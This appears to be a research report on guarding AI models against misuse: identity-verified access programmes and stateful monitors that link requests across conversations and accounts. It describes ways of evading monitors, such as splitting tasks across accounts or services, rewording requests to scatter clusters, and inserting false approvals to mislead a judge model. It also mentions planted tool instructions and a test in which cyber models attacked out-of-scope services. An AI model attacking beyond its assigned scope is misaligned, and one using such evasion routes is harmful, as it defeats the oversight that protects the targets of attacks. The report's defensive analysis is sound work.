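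Verification alone hardly changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. Blue access removes the filters around the model, but the model still refuses these requests because of its training. Verified information helps only if it reaches the part of the system that decides whether to refuse. OpenAI responded by training a separate model that refuses far less and restricting who can use it. The company still monitors its use, but a malicious user who gains access to Daybreak Red will face few refusals, so preventing misuse depends heavily on the check before access is granted.

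The test measures what verified users gain. To do the calculation with real numbers, a company would also need to know what share of honest people and what share of malicious people pass its check, and no AI company appears to have published either figure. The malicious share is especially hard to measure because successful impostors go undetected. A company could estimate it by paying testers to apply under false identities and counting how many get in.

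An identity check also doesn't show whether someone has permission to attack a particular system. OpenAI's terms limit members to systems they own or are explicitly authorised to test, but this is a promise by the user. OpenAI has made more progress on the related problem of keeping models within their assigned targets. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a test that surrounds a hard assignment with easily hacked services that the model must leave alone. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked these services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, it never did. Such a model should do less accidental damage for an honest tester, but staying within scope doesn't protect a victim whom a dishonest user names as the authorised target.

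### Programmes at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October 2026 into three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Approved users | Examples of permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Up to 75 | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits |
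| Specialized Access | Organisations | Up to 25 | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

Individuals need a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can show a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Anthropic favours evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government.

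Other requirements depend on the applicant's word. Organisations attest that they run background checks and use secure logins, and in-house teams confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These statements are still stronger evidence than a sentence typed into a chat, because the applicant makes them under a verified name and can lose access for breaking the rules.

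Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026 with more than 650 partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). The program gives governments, critical infrastructure operators and major technology companies early access to Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may give only their internal security teams access to the model, and must track how employees use it.

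### Biology, where a real laboratory proves less

By May 2025, Anthropic was vetting some biology users by hand and letting them use its models without safety classifiers. It checked whether the organisation was legitimate and followed company policies, and how well it protected information. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, through trusted access, and has a separate programme that lets vetted organisations use its general models for biological work. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause high friction for some researchers with beneficial aims.

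Some of this access is not yet available. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was passing dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology to another model, Opus 5, and that Anthropic planned to open this work to vetted researchers.

A company register can confirm that a laboratory exists, but not what its experiments are for. A penetration tester can at least show a client's written permission, but nobody can confirm that a scientist's interest in a virus is purely medical. Anthropic has warned that bad actors could hide behind the legitimate uses of biology to keep "plausible deniability", KEYT reported.

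Verified facts can give a service enough reason to block users even when it doesn't know their purpose. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a group that got around Anthropic's geographic restrictions and took steps to obscure the purpose of its work. Anthropic didn't know whether the researchers wanted to make a weapon. But a service can observe for itself when users try to evade location rules, and honest researchers have less reason to do so. The evasion therefore raised the odds of a bad purpose enough for Anthropic to block the group.

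### What honest users give up

Members of these programmes lose some privacy. They hand over identity documents, and Anthropic requires most of them to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI has warned that its most permissive models may come with limits on "zero data retention", under which it doesn't store a customer's requests. A consultant who has promised to keep a client's code secret may be unable to accept such terms. The service also holds records linking people's legal names to their most sensitive questions, which a thief or a court might seek.

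Many honest people can't join. OpenAI excludes anyone under 18 and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. An independent tester can't apply for the top tiers at OpenAI or Anthropic. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply to Anthropic's Red Team tier, but only if its business registration is at least a year old and it has at least two testers with offensive security certificates. The total gain from the check is large, but the 99,900 honest people it turned away in the example are worse off, because they were getting full answers before it existed.

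Verification also sometimes fails for no good reason. In 2026, OpenAI corrected a fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual Blue accounts the fault had affected, and asked their owners to apply again without guaranteeing approval. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reports losing access through this fault after more than a month and then failing the new check. OpenAI's support staff can't override such a decision. This is one person's account, and the rejection may have been justified, but an applicant who doesn't learn the reason can't correct a mistake.

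Most people who are turned away can still use the ordinary models, with ordinary safeguards. Being turned away therefore affects a programmer who wants a code review less than a freelance tester whose whole job falls under the restricted category.

### Stolen accounts, lent accounts and insiders

A malicious person doesn't have to pass the check if they can use the account of someone who did. So the malicious users who get through include people who steal or borrow accounts, as well as dishonest employees. The table shows how the net value of serving only verified users changes as the share of malicious users who get through rises, with 90% of honest users still passing.

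| Malicious users who get through | Net value if each does 500 units of harm | Net value if each does 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +874,100 | +649,100 |
| 20% | +799,100 | −100,900 |
| 50% | +649,100 | −1,600,900 |

At the lower level of harm, the programme is still worthwhile with a good deal of leakage. At the higher level, refusing everyone would be better once about 18% of malicious users get in. Account security therefore matters most for the most dangerous capabilities, which is a good reason to require hardware keys even from users who have already verified their identity with a passport.

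A hardware key protects against a thief who tricks someone out of a password, but not against an owner who lends or sells the key. Companies use other measures against this. OpenAI and Google forbid sharing and resale. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts programmatic requests only from approved networks, so a borrower would also need access to the customer's network. Anthropic counts the people using its two upper tiers through its developer console. If an organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until the count is back within the limit.

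None of these measures stops an approved person at an approved firm from misusing the model. If 1 verified person in 18,000 is malicious, a programme with 1,000 teams of 75 people would include about four such people. Background checks may lower that number, but they only cover a person's past.

The attackers who pass the check are also unlikely to be typical. A bored teenager will give up when asked for a photo ID, but a state-backed group can register a company, wait a year and hire certified testers. If the 50 malicious users who pass were responsible for half of the harm that all 1,000 would have done, the check would cut harm by half, not by 95%. The programme in the example would still be worth running, with a net value of 649,100, but it would be least effective against the groups that companies are most worried about.

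### Giving people the result instead of the model

A service can also limit what a user receives, which makes it less important to know exactly who the user is. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can then try to steer the model. In Anthropic's Claude Security product, Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of weaknesses with suggested fixes, but the customer can't ask it to write an attack.

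A list of weaknesses would also help someone who had copied another company's code, so it still matters who owns the code. Security firms can help with this. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme in which approved firms use the models on behalf of their customers, who never get access themselves. The firm agrees the limits of each test with the customer, so it often knows whether the owner of a system wants someone to attack it, which an ID check doesn't show.

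### Models with no gatekeeper

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no company can check who is using it. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, it expected many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes the present as a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen systems before such capabilities spread.

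If attackers in the example could get the same help from an open model nine times out of ten, the limit would again move from 1 malicious sender in 501 to 1 in 51, and the unverified group, at 1 in 106, would fall below it. Turning that group away would deny 99,900 honest users their answers and prevent only 47,500 units of harm, 50 for each of the 950 malicious users, so the service would do better to drop the check. An identity check for a particular capability is thus most useful while few other models have that capability, and its main benefit is the time it gives defenders to find and fix weaknesses first.

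A developer that publishes its weights can't check who uses the model afterwards, but it can try to withhold a capability from everyone, for example by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. This requires no identity documents, but a hospital's security team loses as much as the people attacking the hospital. The developer can't restore the skill only for people it trusts, and anyone with the weights can try to train it back in. A company that hosts its own model can instead block a subject with a filter and narrow the filter later. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier because waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses.

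## Can misuse be detected across conversations and accounts?

An identity check happens once, before a person gets access, and doesn't show what they do afterwards. A service can also judge each request together with the ones that came before it, which researchers call stateful monitoring. In the earlier example, a model answered separate questions about a battery, a motor and a sensor without connecting them to a single robot, but the service could have kept all three questions in its records. Like a verified identity, such records give the service more information to base its decision on, but they don't require the user to hand over documents.

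Stateful monitoring has four steps:

1. The service stores something about each request. It may keep the full text, only the most suspicious requests, or a short list of what the user has obtained.
2. When a new request arrives, the service looks up stored requests that may belong with it, because they came from the same account or because their content is related.
3. A judge, usually a second language model, reads the related material together and decides whether it adds up to a harmful task.
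4. If the judge raises a flag, the service refuses the request, blocks the account or passes the case to a person.

### Why single questions are hard to flag

Brown and colleagues also used their benchmark, which measures how much guarded models help attackers, to test detectors. They split dangerous questions that strong models refuse, and milder exam questions that the same models answer, into pieces. They then tested whether Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, could tell the two sets of pieces apart, and repeated the test with jailbreak prompts. The table shows the classifier's AUROC, where 0.5 again means guessing.

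| Classifier | Jailbreak prompts | Decomposed questions |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| After training on a fifth of the prompts | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The classifier was trained on prompts from the same attacker it would later face, an advantage real defenders rarely have. Decomposed questions were still harder for it to detect than jailbreaks. Both groups of questions dealt with hazardous subjects, so the classifier couldn't rely on topic alone, as it might with ordinary traffic.

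### What to store

The simplest choice is to keep a fixed window of each user's latest requests. Brown and colleagues found that this works when about half of a user's questions are harmful, but an attacker can push the harmful ones out of the window by asking many harmless ones in between.

Their alternative keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious questions, however old they are, and a judge reads them all before labelling the user. They tested it on histories of 10 to 400 questions. AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as the judge, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model.

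This buffer works only if the harmful questions look at least slightly more suspicious than the rest. Isak and Dressman built a detector, Magnet, that instead records what the user has obtained. Experts first break each kind of attack into the parts it requires. After each conversation, a model reads only the assistant's answers and marks which parts they supplied, which gives a list of zeros and ones, v. The user's inventory after n conversations is

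V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

An entry in the inventory V is 1 if any conversation supplied that part. Suppose an attack needs four parts. If the first conversation supplies (1, 0, 0, 0), the second nothing and the third (0, 0, 1, 0), the inventory is (1, 0, 1, 0), or two parts of four. The service flags the user when the inventory covers a chosen share of any attack's list. Harmless conversations don't lower the count because an entry never returns to 0, and repeated requests for the same part don't raise it.

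Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 test cases. One of them keeps the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history. This design comes from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), which also introduces a benchmark of attacks spread over many sessions.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each conversation alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
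| Keeps the 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

Most of the improvement came from using the history at all. Magnet caught about five more attacks than the 20-message detector. Its catch rate also fell somewhat less when the researchers flooded a history with copies of one attack conversation. With 25 copies, Magnet's rate fell from 73% to 66%, while the other detector's fell from 59% to 43%.

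Magnet can find only attacks whose parts experts have listed in advance, and the tests covered just two kinds of attack. The inventory also doesn't record a user's purpose, so a trainer who builds mock phishing emails for a company's staff would fill the phishing list as quickly as a criminal.

### Finding the requests that belong together

Services usually search text with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. This finds questions with similar wording or subjects, but the pieces of a split task may share neither. Liao and colleagues give the example of someone who plans to sell fake concert tickets and asks about ticket security features, home printing, photos for online listings and resale sites.

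The researchers instead trained a small embedding model, with 22 million parameters, to match questions that shared a hidden goal. Each training batch contained pairs of questions from the same split task along with questions from other tasks, and training moved the embeddings of each pair closer together and pushed the rest apart. On held-out questions, they then measured recall at 10, the share of a question's companions from the same task that appeared among its ten nearest matches.

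| Embedding model | Parameters | Recall at 10, original wording | Recall at 10, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to match goals | 22 million | 76.6% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 600 million | 71.9% | 58.8% |
| Harrier | 600 million | 70.5% | 56.5% |
| The small model before this training | 22 million | 69.1% | 53.0% |

A judge then read each reworded question together with its nearest matches. As the judge, Llama 3.1 8B caught 49.5% of the harmful tasks with one match and 76.5% with five. With five matches, 91% of its flags were correct. It caught 77.5% when the matches were replaced with five true companions chosen at random, so search was no longer the main obstacle for this judge.

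The search became harder when the researchers hid the test questions among 50,000 real user questions, where the nearest match was a true companion 95.7% of the time. Adding five lookalikes per test question, which resembled it but had different goals, reduced this to 77.2%. In the hardest version of the test, the five embedding models ranked a true companion first for 88–96% of questions from harmless tasks but only 51–62% of those from harmful ones.

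Liao and colleagues present their method as a way to monitor traffic and sort cases for attention, "not a deployable end-to-end defense". A wrong match can make unrelated past questions look like parts of a harmful goal, and the service might then block an innocent user. The researchers leave each service to set and test its own thresholds.

### Grouping requests from different accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that searches for misuse across all of a service's accounts while requests are still arriving. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspiciousness. The system then groups the request with related ones from any account by adding it to the cluster with the nearest centre or starting a new cluster. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious distinct requests. If the new request scores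 fairly high, or its cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads the new request alongside those the cluster has kept and decides whether to allow it. Comparing requests with cluster centres takes far less work than comparing them with every past request, and about 99% of traffic is hardly delayed.

The researchers tested the monitor by having one AI agent split hacking exercises among other agents in separate accounts. They hid each attack among harmless conversations and counted it as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request.

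| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.5% |

Grouping also caught attacks earlier, before the attackers reached the most harmful stages. Both monitors did worse as harmless traffic increased, and Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the advantage of grouping narrows when that traffic becomes very large. A commercial service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

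### Judging the pieces together

Finding the right pieces helps only if the judge recognises what they mean together. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, test this step with about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some, the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In others, a tool such as an email reader returns a planted instruction. Each transcript covers one agent in one conversation, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a service can link accounts.

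The researchers compared 17 ways of setting up a monitor. For each, they chose a threshold that flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts and measured how many harmful ones it caught. These are some of the results with Gemma 4, an open model from Google, as the monitor:

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks caught | Planted instructions caught |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78.4% | 81.5% |
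| The whole conversation, for harmful intent | 95.6% | No usable threshold |
| The whole conversation, for harm in the agent's current action | 94.3% | 99.7% |
| Quotes that a first model picks from the conversation | 93.2% | 99.5% |
| User and tool messages, with worked examples in the prompt | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |

The table shows no usable threshold where every setting that flagged anything also flagged more than 10% of the harmless transcripts. The monitors that judged the conversation's content failed on planted instructions because the harmless transcripts also contained them, and the agent had ignored them. Monitors that judged the agent's actions avoided this problem.

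Ready-made safety classifiers showed a similar weakness. Llama Guard 4, given the benchmark's own policy, caught 89.5% of split tasks but only 52.0% of planted instructions. Qwen3Guard caught 69.3% of split tasks and 24.2% of planted instructions.

Pramod and colleagues also checked whether each monitor's first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and its completion of the overall goal. On split tasks, the monitor that worked from quotes first flagged within this window 49.5% of the time, and the one that judged the whole conversation for intent did so only 16.6% of the time. Almost all the flags outside the window came too early, usually during preparation. An early flag can still stop an attack, but honest work may begin with the same steps. On most models, the monitors that judged actions also flagged 28–48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step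 and did no harm.

A monitor that flags 10% of harmless transcripts would be hard to use on a large service. When Pramod and colleagues lowered the limit on these false alarms to 2%, five of the six main results with Gemma 4 had no usable threshold.

### Ten thousand innocent accounts

Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its monitor catches 90% of the malicious accounts and flags 1% of the innocent ones. It flags 90 malicious accounts and 9,999 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 112 is correct.

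| Innocent accounts wrongly flagged | Number of innocent accounts | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 1 in 1,112 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 1 in 2 |

The published monitors perform in the range of the first two rows. Brown and colleagues set their detector to catch 90% of harmful cases when 1 question in 1,000 was harmful. When the detector judged questions singly, 0.3% of its flags were correct. When it used the buffer, 13.9% were correct, so about six flags in seven were still wrong.

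False flags also add up across a user's conversations. If a monitor wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless conversations, and its mistakes are independent, a user with 50 harmless conversations has about an even chance of being flagged at least once. In practice, the monitor would probably wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as toxicologists and security testers, whose honest work looks suspicious.

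How a service should respond to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. With the earlier harm ratio of 500 to 1, a service should refuse a request when more than 1 in 501 senders is malicious. A flagged group with 1 malicious account in 112 is above that threshold, so refusing its riskiest requests is reasonable. A wrongful ban harms an honest user much more than a wrongful refusal. If it does 100 times the damage, and banning a malicious account prevents the same harm as refusing its request, the threshold rises to 1 in 6, and the flag alone can't justify a ban.

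People could review the flagged accounts, but at 15 minutes each, the 10,089 cases would take about 2,500 hours. A second automatic check with the same error rates would leave 81 malicious accounts and 100 innocent ones flagged, if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Two checks that read the same history are likely to make the same mistakes, so the second should use other evidence, such as a verified employer.

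### Several accounts, several services

An attacker can evade a monitor that follows single accounts by splitting the attack among several. If an attack needs five parts and the service flags any user who has three, one account triggers the flag at the third part, but five accounts with one part each never do. Isak and Dressman assumed an attacker who keeps to one user ID. They suggest that a service could link accounts through payment details, devices, login tokens or internet addresses, but they did not test this. Such links can also group unrelated people. Thousands of students may share one university's internet address, and their combined questions would soon cover every part of several attacks.

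Brown and colleagues argue that switching accounts has drawbacks for the attacker, because each new account may need its own payment or verification details, and the switching can look unusual. Stricter identity checks would make switching harder.

A service can group requests by content without knowing which accounts belong to the same person. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues had six people attack their monitor for two months under 1,159 user IDs, with full view of its scores and clusters. Besides split tasks, the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tried many variants of the same trick and the variants still resembled each other when the attacker changed IDs.

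The testers also found ways around the monitor. Varying the vocabulary could spread one attack across neighbouring clusters, so the researchers changed the monitor to compare each request with several related clusters. Some testers wrote false approvals into their requests to mislead the judge, and the monitor caught 82% of those sessions. The researchers conclude that an attacker who works hard to disguise their requests can still complete part of a task.

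AI companies have published little about how well they detect misuse spread across conversations or accounts. Brown and colleagues describe Clio, an Anthropic system that groups millions of conversations and can reveal coordinated abuse, but note that its developers published no measurements of how well it does this. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic pieced together evidence from separate sessions, according to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues. Anthropic's report does not specify how the attackers divided their work among accounts. The case shows that a company can link such activity and ban the accounts involved, but not how much of this misuse it catches or how many innocent accounts the same search flagged.

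No single company can see the whole of a task that an attacker divides among several companies. Isak and Dressman expect that sending each piece to whichever model is least likely to refuse it would work better than the attacks they tested. An attacker can also do the easy pieces with a model on their own computer, which leaves no record with any company, and send out only the hard ones. A monitor would then have fewer requests to connect. But only a few services can answer the hardest questions, so those services would still see the pieces that matter most.

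### What the service has to keep

Stateful monitoring needs records, so how long a service keeps them limits what it can find. If a service deletes conversations after 30 days and an attacker asks one question every five weeks, the service never holds two of the questions at once. Stateful monitoring also cannot cover customers whose requests the service has promised not to store.

Keeping records for longer puts honest users' privacy at risk. Liao and colleagues list consent, access control and auditing among the problems a real deployment would have to solve. A search for suspicious requests also tends to collect people's most private ones, including questions about drugs, illness or violence at home.

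Some designs need to store less data than others. Brown and colleagues' buffer holds at most 30 questions per user. Magnet's inventory needs only one bit for each listed part, so a service could delete the conversations and keep the bits. That would protect users if someone stole the records, but it would make mistakes harder to correct. If an inventory wrongly included a weapon part, neither the user nor a reviewer could check it against the original conversation.

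### Does more thinking help once the history is in view?

A judge that sees all the pieces of a task has much of the information that the answering model lacked. If it still fails to recognise the task, the cause can be too little reasoning, as in the earlier tests with long inputs, where more reasoning effort helped.

Pramod and colleagues found that showing a monitor the whole conversation improved detection more reliably than asking it to reason step by step. They ran four monitor prompts with and without an instruction to reason. On split tasks, the instruction raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.04 with Gemma 4 and lowered it by up to 0.02 with Qwen3.6. Showing the whole conversation instead of the current message raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.09 on all nine models that ran both versions. Many of these monitors already scored above 0.9, which left little room for improvement.

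Larger judges gave mixed results. Llama 3 70B gained much more from Brown and colleagues' buffer than the smaller Llama Guard. But when Liao and colleagues gave judges five retrieved questions, Qwen3-14B caught 58.5% of harmful tasks, while the smaller Qwen3-8B caught 74.1%. The larger model's flags were correct slightly more often, so it seems to have had a higher threshold for flagging. Neither study varied a judge's thinking budget.

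If longer thinking does help, a service can limit the compute it needs by using it selectively. Suppose lighter checks pass 1 request in 100 to a judge that thinks for 20,000 tokens, an average of 200 tokens across all requests. Using the same amount to examine each request separately would reveal nothing about the other conversations.

Some histories would remain ambiguous however long the judge thought, because a robotics student and someone who wants the same robot to cause harm could ask the same questions in the same order.
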